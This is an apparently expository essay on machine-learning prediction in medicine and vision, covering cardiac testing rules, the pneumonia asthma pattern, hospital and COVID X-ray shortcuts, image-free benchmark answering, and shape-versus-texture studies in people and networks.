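One explanation is salience. A symptom is the first thing a doctor hears about, while two years of blood results take effort to read. Another is representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how typical it looks. Suppose 2% of patients have a blockage, and chest pain occurs in 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. Then about 11% of patients with chest pain have a blockage. A doctor who judges by representativeness will put the figure higher, because chest pain is six times as common with a blockage as without one. The data fit this explanation rather well. Once Mullainathan and Obermeyer accounted for the nine symptoms typical of a blockage, the other symptoms had little influence on testing.

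Among the patients who were tested, those with high symptom risk did not have more blockages than the full model predicted. This counts against the explanation that the doctors knew more about the pain than the model did. The model had one symptom from the front desk, whereas a doctor can ask whether the pain spreads to the arm. In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) used a similar comparison for scans that look for blood clots in the lungs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer note that those researchers also found that doctors over-tested patients whose earlier diagnoses were based on symptoms.

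### The three-question tree

The best-known argument for few cues in this field comes from a small rural hospital in Michigan. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, report that its doctors sent about 90% of patients with a suspected heart problem to the coronary care unit, but only 25% of those sent had had a heart attack. The doctors' choices were no better than chance, since sending 90% of patients there at random would also catch about 90% of the heart attacks.

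Researchers gave the doctors a pocket card, the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. To use it, a doctor checked which of seven symptoms and signs the patient had, found the matching entries in a chart of about 50 probabilities, and used a calculator. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, handed out the cards and withdrew them in alternate weeks. Having the card made no difference, but use of the coronary care unit had already dropped at least six months before the trial, after a talk that explained the chart. The odds of a patient being sent there fell to 0.165 times their earlier level. If the probability had been 90%, it would have fallen to about 60%. The doctors now did as well as the chart at its best, whether or not they had the card.

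They could hardly have memorised 50 probabilities. Green and Mehr suspected that the doctors had simply learned which facts to look at, and *Making decisions about admitting patients* (1997), an editorial published with the study, likewise credits the focused teaching of a few sensible variables. Green and Mehr then built a decision tree with three questions:

1. Does the ECG show a particular change in what is called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
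2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, a regular nursing bed is enough.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of a few other warning signs, such as a previous heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If so, send the patient to the unit, and otherwise to a regular bed.

According to Wegwarth and colleagues, the tree sent a larger share of heart attack patients to the unit than either the doctors or the chart did. Its false alarm rate, the share of other patients it sent there unnecessarily, was comparatively low.

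The trial year had only 89 patients. If a quarter of them had heart attacks, the tree's sensitivity (the share of heart attacks it caught) would depend on about 22 people. A rule that misses one heart attack in ten on average would still catch all 22 about 10% of the time. The tree's ranking above the chart is therefore weakly supported, though the improvement on the doctors' original habits is much easier to believe.

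Larger studies support a more modest claim for short rules. *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* describes a simple protocol that researchers built using data from 1,379 patients and tested on 4,770 others. It caught 88.0% of heart attacks, against 87.8% for the doctors, and correctly ruled out a heart attack in 74% of patients without one, against 71%. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports that after another hospital adopted a rule based on the ECG and three clinical facts, the share of patients without major complications who went to a less intensive ward rose from 21% to 36%. Safety appeared no worse, but that comparison is weak because only nine patients had complications in the period before the rule.

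### Why the verdicts differ

The two groups of researchers asked different questions about different patients. Green and Mehr's doctors already suspected a heart problem and had to decide which type of hospital bed the patient needed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer included everyone who came to the emergency department, even people with a sprained ankle, and asked who should have been tested. A decision tree that begins with an ECG can't help a patient who never had one, and some of the most serious missed cases were patients like this.

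The tree also used ST changes, a cue that the large model lacked. In the appendix to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study (2021), among patients with the same predicted risk, tests were 25 percentage points more likely to find a blockage in those with ST elevation, one kind of ST change. As with the CDC's latest figure in the flu forecasts, one good cue can be more useful than many weaker ones, and the comparison between 49 variables and 224 does not include this cue.

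The benchmarks were different too. Doctors who send nearly everyone to coronary care are easy to beat, and the doctors in the study of 4,770 patients were far better. The tree's more impressive rival is the chart, which researchers had validated on several thousand patients in New England. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that the chart may have fitted those patients too closely to work as well elsewhere, since ignoring cues can protect a rule from fitting noise. That is possible, but Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, found that the chart stayed accurate in a new setting, with a correlation of 0.925 between predicted and actual risk. However, doctors used it for only 2.8% of eligible patients, which gives a rule they can remember a real advantage.

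Sample size explains much of the rest. A penalised regression could make good use of 224 variables with 5,188 tested visits, roughly 750 of which revealed a blockage, but not with 89 patients. More variables do not always help, since Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) found in *FFTrees* that short trees predicted about as well as regression and random forests on ten datasets. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer have better evidence on whether this hospital's doctors were missing something, because they tracked the patients' outcomes. A fair comparison would test the tree and the large model on the same patients and give both the ECG.

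### Predictors that measure care

None of this shows that the large model found the causes of heart attacks. Diabetes helps cause blockages, but chest pain is an anti-causal feature, meaning that the blockage causes it, so relieving the pain with morphine would not open the artery. A past procedure reflects a doctor's earlier decision. The lasso's choice among correlated variables is also partly arbitrary, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer acknowledge, so the 224 variables it selected are not a list of causes. The natural experiment does give causal evidence, but only about the effect of testing.

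Prediction may be enough for choosing whom to test, if the patterns hold. The accuracy figures come from other patients at the same hospital in the same years, so they measure in-domain accuracy. The Medicare analysis repeated the method on national data but did not test the hospital's model at other hospitals.

There is a further problem when the recorded outcome is not quite the illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, trained a model to predict which emergency patients would soon have a stroke. Some of the top predictors made sense, such as an earlier stroke or heart disease. Others were odd: accidental injuries, screening for colon cancer, acute sinusitis. Sinusitis does not cause strokes, but people who see a doctor about it are people who see doctors. A stroke gets into the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor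 then diagnoses it:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) · P(seeks care, given a stroke) · P(diagnosis, given both)

Suppose two groups have the same 1% risk of a stroke, and doctors diagnose every stroke among patients who seek care. If 90% of one group seek care and 45% of the other do, the recorded rates are 0.9% and 0.45%. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as twice as likely to have a stroke. The habit of seeking care is a hidden confounder because it affects whether both sinusitis and stroke are recorded. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because those records have the same gap. Adding features could make the error worse by giving the model more ways to detect who uses the hospital.

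*Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (Mullainathan, 2021) describes a score for choosing patients who need extra help, in which use of care was again a proxy for illness. At the score that qualified patients for this help, Black patients had over a quarter more chronic illness than white patients.

The heart-attack study is also exposed to this problem, though less so. Its records include a later heart attack only if the patient returned to the same group of hospitals, so people who went elsewhere or stayed at home count as healthy. The data on deaths came from Social Security records, which cover patients whether or not they came back.

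## Pneumonia: predictions that learned hospital practice

Hospital records are much less likely to miss a death than a stroke, which can go unrecorded if the patient never sees a doctor. But whether someone with pneumonia dies depends partly on how the hospital treats them. A model's predictions of death therefore reflect the treatment as well as the illness, even if the data don't record the treatment.

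### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard model that gives each feature a single weight. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

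The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. According to Caruana's account of the project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

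The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data. But they had no good way to look for other patterns like it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually intensive care, a network might treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as one visible weight that they could change.

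### Risk with and without treatment

As a forecast, the asthma rule was correct. Caruana (2022) says that a model containing it suits health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing practice, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Someone deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. These invented figures show how different the two risks can be:

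| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death at home | 30% | 15% |
| Usual treatment | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Share of those deaths that treatment prevents | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Risk of death under usual care | 5% | 10% |

A model trained on this hospital's records will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will send home the patients with asthma, and 30 in every 100 will die instead of 5.

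The model estimates P(death | asthma, usual care), but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, sent home). If almost no patients with asthma went home, the records cannot be used to estimate the second probability, however many features or patients they contain. As with the stroke model, testing on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, and the asthma rule would improve the test score. A randomised trial could estimate the missing probability, but doctors could hardly send home patients they believed to be in danger.

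If the doctors were right, asthma reduced deaths by getting people into intensive care, so the asthma rule is not, strictly speaking, a spurious correlation. But that causal effect depended on the admission policy that the model was supposed to change.

### Reading a model term by term

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

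g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died, and g is the logit function from the flu model. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Training determines the shape of each function. The finished model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms, and a doctor can view each as a graph.

The terms add up to the logit of the patient's risk. An average risk of about 10% corresponds to a starting value of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and all terms other than age and fever are zero, the total is −0.85, which is a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

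The graph for asthma showed the same reduction in risk as the old rule. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. An expert can delete it on the mere suspicion that something is wrong, but needs medical knowledge to decide how large the corrected effect should be. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy in this case. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

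Other graphs looked suspicious too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. It was also lower when nobody had measured blood urea, probably because doctors do not order that test for people who look well.

The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that patients with asthma get special treatment, but the 46 features recorded neither fact. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted their beliefs, but they could easily miss a misleading rule that agreed with what they believed. Reading every term also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. For a second task with 3,956 features, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

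### Recognising the hospital from an X-ray

A network trained on X-rays has no asthma term to inspect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three hospital systems.

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
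| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from both sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The first figure makes the network look better than it was. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The mixed set was easier because the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Among random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, a rule that ignored what the X-rays show and rated every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image would rank about 73% correctly and tie on another 25%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 with a rule of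 this kind.

Networks can easily identify which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the image to mark left or right, and its style differed between hospitals, but most other regions of the image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated ward patients from emergency patients without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

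To test whether the pneumonia networks were using the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
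| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, although only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise.

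In the original data, pooling the two hospitals' data inflated the internal result but doesn't seem to have made the network worse for a new hospital. The network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than networks trained on the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), and its score there was no lower than its scores within each training hospital.

Using a hospital's pneumonia rate is reasonable when the images come from hospitals with different rates, but it doesn't help a doctor distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Part of the difference in rates may have come from the labels, because Mount Sinai images counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

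### COVID-19 detectors

The first COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut, because their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any feature that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors using positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did not eliminate this drop.

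DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their earlier value for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

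External testing helps, but it can miss a shortcut that both datasets share. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning also differed between positive and negative images in Valencia, so even the reduced score there may partly reflect positioning. The networks may also have learned real signs of disease. When they trained another network to make negative images look positive, it changed the markers and the edges of the picture but also made the lungs cloudier.

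Some shortcuts come from treatment, as in the asthma case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for models that detect collapsed lungs. Such a model might score well at every hospital that uses drains, yet miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

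### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports tests with networks trained to detect particular technical differences between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This does not rule out shortcuts the networks were not designed to find. Using data from one hospital also does not guarantee consistent performance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second, mostly later dataset from the same institution.

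Another approach is to break the correlations artificially. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a single abnormality to a real chest X-ray. Training on the edited images largely corrected the shortcuts, but the model still predicted pneumonia too often in images with an added lung mass. The model also tended to miss one abnormality when another was present, probably because each edit added only one. On data from other hospitals, models trained on many more real patients were more accurate.

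Researchers can also try to erase information about the source. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could still predict which part of a collection an X-ray came from, using labels based on how the files were organised. Erasing more of this information also reduced accuracy on the medical task further. A probe's success does not prove that the network uses the source information, and Bouaziz and colleagues do not treat their labels as verified hospitals. They also report good transfer to new data. A network trained first on unlabelled chest X-rays and then on NIH labels had an AUC of 0.88 on a different collection.

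### Answering without the image

Large multimodal models accept text and images together, and researchers often test them with multiple-choice questions about medical pictures. As a check, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the pictures from questions from two medical journals. The accuracy of GPT-5, then a leading model, fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the other.

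A written case history can legitimately suggest a diagnosis, so Gu and colleagues also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the picture and 37.7% without it. Guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, its accuracy without the picture fell to 20%. The original wrong options had apparently helped it, perhaps because it had seen similar questions in training. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% without the picture because it usually refused to answer, as a doctor would want. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that gives credit for declining to diagnose, by counting "none of the above" as correct when the mammogram is missing, blank or unrelated.

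Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images, across six general and medical benchmarks. That figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the models could answer without images. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the text of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists.

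That result shows that the benchmark is a poor test of whether models use images, but it does not show that other models fail to use images when they have them. *PathoJev* (2026) reports that removing the images lowered the scores of a model for microscope slides by 6.7 to 35.5 percentage points on seven of eight benchmarks. Gu and colleagues also replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But a model that didn't use the pictures would have given the same answers as before and got nearly all the new questions wrong, so GPT-5 must have been using many of the pictures.

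Benchmarks can be repaired to some extent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited six medical benchmarks, on which models averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. In some questions the correct option was noticeably longer than the others, and evening out the lengths lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. They then selected and repaired 1,000 questions, on which accuracy without the image was only 5.2%. That is far below chance, so it partly reflects the selection of questions that models get wrong without the image. On *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans designed to resist shortcuts, the text-only score is still 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for chance. Clinicians who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 48.9%.

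Models often describe an image even when they haven't been given one. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose pictures they had not supplied, it frequently reported serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. Specialised models may fail less alarmingly. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), five models that write X-ray reports mentioned no abnormal findings when given a blank image, although ideally they would have asked for a valid image.

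Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to ordinary training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has an average training error, measured by the usual logarithmic loss, that exceeds that of the best model overall by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, an image that settles the matter adds only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Training therefore gives the model less reason to use the image when the text is a good guide. It also gives no guidance about missing images if every training question comes with the right one.

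Ahmed and colleagues added training examples with blank or wrong images, for which the correct response was to decline to answer. Across ten models, the rate of unsupported answers to such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models decline some valid questions. One model declined 3.5% to 25% of them across four training runs.

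## Learning new objects: people and image networks

*Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) compares how people and networks learn to sort the same kinds of images into five categories. The researchers invented the objects, so neither people nor networks had experience with them, and the researchers could decide how well each feature predicted the category. X-rays are a poor basis for this comparison because radiologists have years of experience with them and nobody controls which features occur together.

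### The task

Each image showed 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments was the object's shape. Every category had its own shape and also a second distinguishing feature, which differed between four versions of the task:

- a patch of a particular colour at a particular location
- one segment of a particular colour
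- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

Other details varied at random. Twenty-five people did each version. They saw an image for one second, chose a category and then learned whether they were right. They completed five rounds, each with 60 training images followed by a test of 40 new images without feedback.

Malhotra and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 2,000 images for each version. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image and combines the results over many layers. ResNet-50 had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so, like the participants, it started with prior visual learning.

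The tests used four kinds of image, and a learner's pattern of scores across them reveals which feature it uses:

| Test image | Uses shape | Uses the second feature | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: shape and second feature from the same category | High | High | High |
| Conflict: shape from one category, second feature from another | High | Low | Medium |
| Shape only | High | Low | High |
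| Non-shape only | Low | High | High |

In the first three rows, an answer counts as correct if it matches the shape, and in the last row if it matches the second feature. Suppose objects in category 1 are red with shape A, and those in category 2 are blue with shape B. A conflict image might show shape A in blue. Someone who puts it in category 1 is going by shape.

As a benchmark, Malhotra and colleagues calculated what a learner with no initial preference would conclude from the training images. When the second feature is the colour of the whole figure, this ideal learner uses Bayes' rule in the form

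P(category | shape, colour) ∝ P(category) · P(shape | category) · P(colour | category).

The ideal learner estimates the probability of a given shape in a category as (n + 1)/(N + 5), where N is the number of training images in that category, n is the number with that shape, and 5 is the number of possible shapes. It treats colour the same way. After 60 images of each category, the estimate is 61/65 for the usual shape and 1/65 for any other. For a conflict image, the category indicated by shape and the one indicated by colour are then tied at about 49% each. If only 48 of the 60 images had a recognisable shape, and the learner leaves out the others when it counts shapes, the odds become 61 to 49 in favour of the category indicated by colour. The ideal learner therefore uses both features and gives slightly more weight to the more dependable one.

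### People kept to one global feature

In the first set of experiments, both features predicted the category perfectly. When the second feature was a patch, a segment or the average size, people did well on every kind of test image that included the shape, even when the two features conflicted. With the second feature alone, they averaged 20% to 24% correct, compared with 20% for guessing.

In the second set, with new participants, the shape appeared in only 80% of the training images, while the second feature appeared in all of them. People still went by shape in those three versions and averaged only 18% to 24% correct with the second feature alone, so they had missed a feature that was always right. This reduced their training accuracy fairly little, though. A person who used shape where it was present and guessed elsewhere would get 84% of the training images right, which may have seemed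 good enough. Malhotra and colleagues found nobody who switched from one feature to the other during training.

The version with the colour of the whole figure gave a different result. Twelve people relied mainly on shape and 13 mainly on colour, so the average scores misleadingly suggested that people used both features, as the ideal learner does. When shape was present in only 80% of training images, the split was 7 to 18. That may mean people respond a little to how well a feature predicts, but with groups of 25 the change could easily be chance. People seem to be biased towards global features, including shape, and most settled on a single feature.

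### Features people could see but not learn

Shape might have distracted people from the other features, so Malhotra and colleagues removed it by placing the segments at random, and trained new groups of ten people on these images. People who could use the colour of the whole figure got 98.7% of the test images right, and those who could use patch size got 52.4%. Those who could use a segment's colour scored 21.5% and those who could use a single patch scored 17.5%, no better than guessing. The network learned all four features.

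In a further experiment, the researchers told people which kind of feature to look for, showed them two examples, gave them three seconds per image and paid them more. The patch and segment groups still did no better than chance. Poor eyesight cannot explain this, because in a pilot study, people who had to remember a patch's position and point to it afterwards typically missed by only a quarter of the patch's width.

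Malhotra and colleagues suspect that people ignored local features because of limited memory. To discover which segment matters, a person has to hold five colours in mind and compare them with those in earlier images of the same category. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that people ignored these features because they were hard to learn, regardless of how well they predicted the category. However, people also had much less practice than the network. They saw a few hundred images once each, while the network generally trained on its 2,000 images until it classified more than 99% of them correctly. Malhotra and colleagues accept that with much longer training some people might switch to a more predictive feature such as patch size.

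### The networks also relied on one feature

When both features were equally predictive, ResNet-50 did well with the second feature alone and worse with shape alone. Its score with shape alone was still above chance in three of the four versions. On conflict images, it mostly followed the second feature. When shape was present in only 80% of the training images, the network relied almost entirely on the second feature, and its score with shape alone fell close to chance in most versions. Two other convolutional networks behaved similarly.

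It would therefore be wrong to describe this as a contest between a model that uses many features and people who use few. Only the ideal learner made full use of both. The network and the people each leaned on one, but the network's choice depended on which feature predicted best in the new task, while people mostly kept the preference they came with. (Why a network picks one of two equally good features is a separate question.)

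Malhotra and colleagues tested whether the network differed from people only because it lacked human-like prior experience. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to favour shape by replacing the textures in its training photographs. When the features were equally predictive, this network made more use of shape. But when the second feature was more predictive, it used that feature instead, even after the team froze 49 of its 50 layers so that only the last could learn. The frozen layers must still have carried information about colour, size and position, which the last layer used.

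These results don't show whether people or networks are better at finding causes. The experimenters assigned each category both a shape and a second feature, so neither feature was closer to a cause than the other. The network's flexibility would help if the rule stayed the same but hurt if the next batch of objects lacked the predictive patch.

### Cats with elephant skin

The network trained towards shape came from an earlier study that started a long dispute about whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 cue-conflict images, in which the two features indicate different objects. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified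 it as an elephant, whereas people usually go by the outline in such images. The study summarised the answers as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

leaving out answers that matched neither. The result was 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50.

The network could do most of its training task using texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that was limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show how an object's parts fit together. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and it classified images more accurately under most kinds of distortion. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard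 network. Training on both kinds of picture avoided most of that loss.

### Removing one feature at a time

Cue-conflict images have serious faults. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the supposed textures often contain pieces of outline. People in the original study also answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

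Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, people's agreement about what they saw was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. The shape-bias score also does not show how well a network uses either feature. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

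Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time instead of setting features against each other. They used ordinary photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained after each change. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares, using 3-by-3 for global shape and 6-by-6 for local shape. They smoothed surfaces to weaken texture and turned the pictures grey to remove colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

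| Feature weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the squares caused the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to collapse. The squares kept their textures, so a network that relied on texture alone should have stayed accurate. This is good evidence that the ResNet-50 depended on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

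The study's title somewhat overstates the results. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape, so the larger drop under shuffling could partly reflect the stronger treatment. It is safer to compare people and networks under the same treatment. When texture was weakened, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The older network therefore depended on texture more than people do, even if texture was not its main feature. Better training reduced the difference without changing the network's architecture.

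The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture depended more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite images, where a field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) scrambled the positions of features inside networks instead of cutting up the pictures. Accuracy fell greatly on sketches, which have no texture, but only a little on photographs of animals.

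### Using both shape and texture

A model can get better at recognising shape without getting worse at recognising texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests models on generated pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair are made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it recognises both. Local texture cannot distinguish the two pictures, so a model cannot raise its score by becoming worse at texture.

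The best of 86 models came close to human performance on the anagrams. Two models with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet scored 24% and 78% on them, and the better one had learned from images paired with text. Training on restyled pictures greatly increased networks' shape bias but barely improved their anagram scores. Much of the apparent gain in shape bias may therefore have come from weaker use of texture.

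Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. They scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among its possible answers. Across 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those that used shape better tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, as did those that used texture better. However, this result covers only in-domain accuracy, and using more features could still reduce accuracy outside that domain.

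### Models that also read text

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, are closer to people on the original test. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured shape biases of about 53% to 74% when the models answered multiple-choice questions. Rewording the question moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. Learning from language may itself encourage the use of shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to image networks' training shifted them from texture towards shape.

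Newer models still differ from people, but not in a consistent direction. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested open models on seven kinds of conflict between cues and collected ten human answers for every image. None of the seven set shape against texture, but the closest combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse structure 80% of the time, while four of the models did so 42% to 60% of the time. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, people chose the pictured object 68% of the time, less often than one model (93%) but more often than another (57%).

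Instructions helped only with some features. The four models went by the written word more than 98% of the time when told to, but by the coarse structure only 57% to 68% of the time. Probes suggested that this was partly because several of the features for which instructions worked poorly were hard to detect in the visual information that reached the language part of the model.

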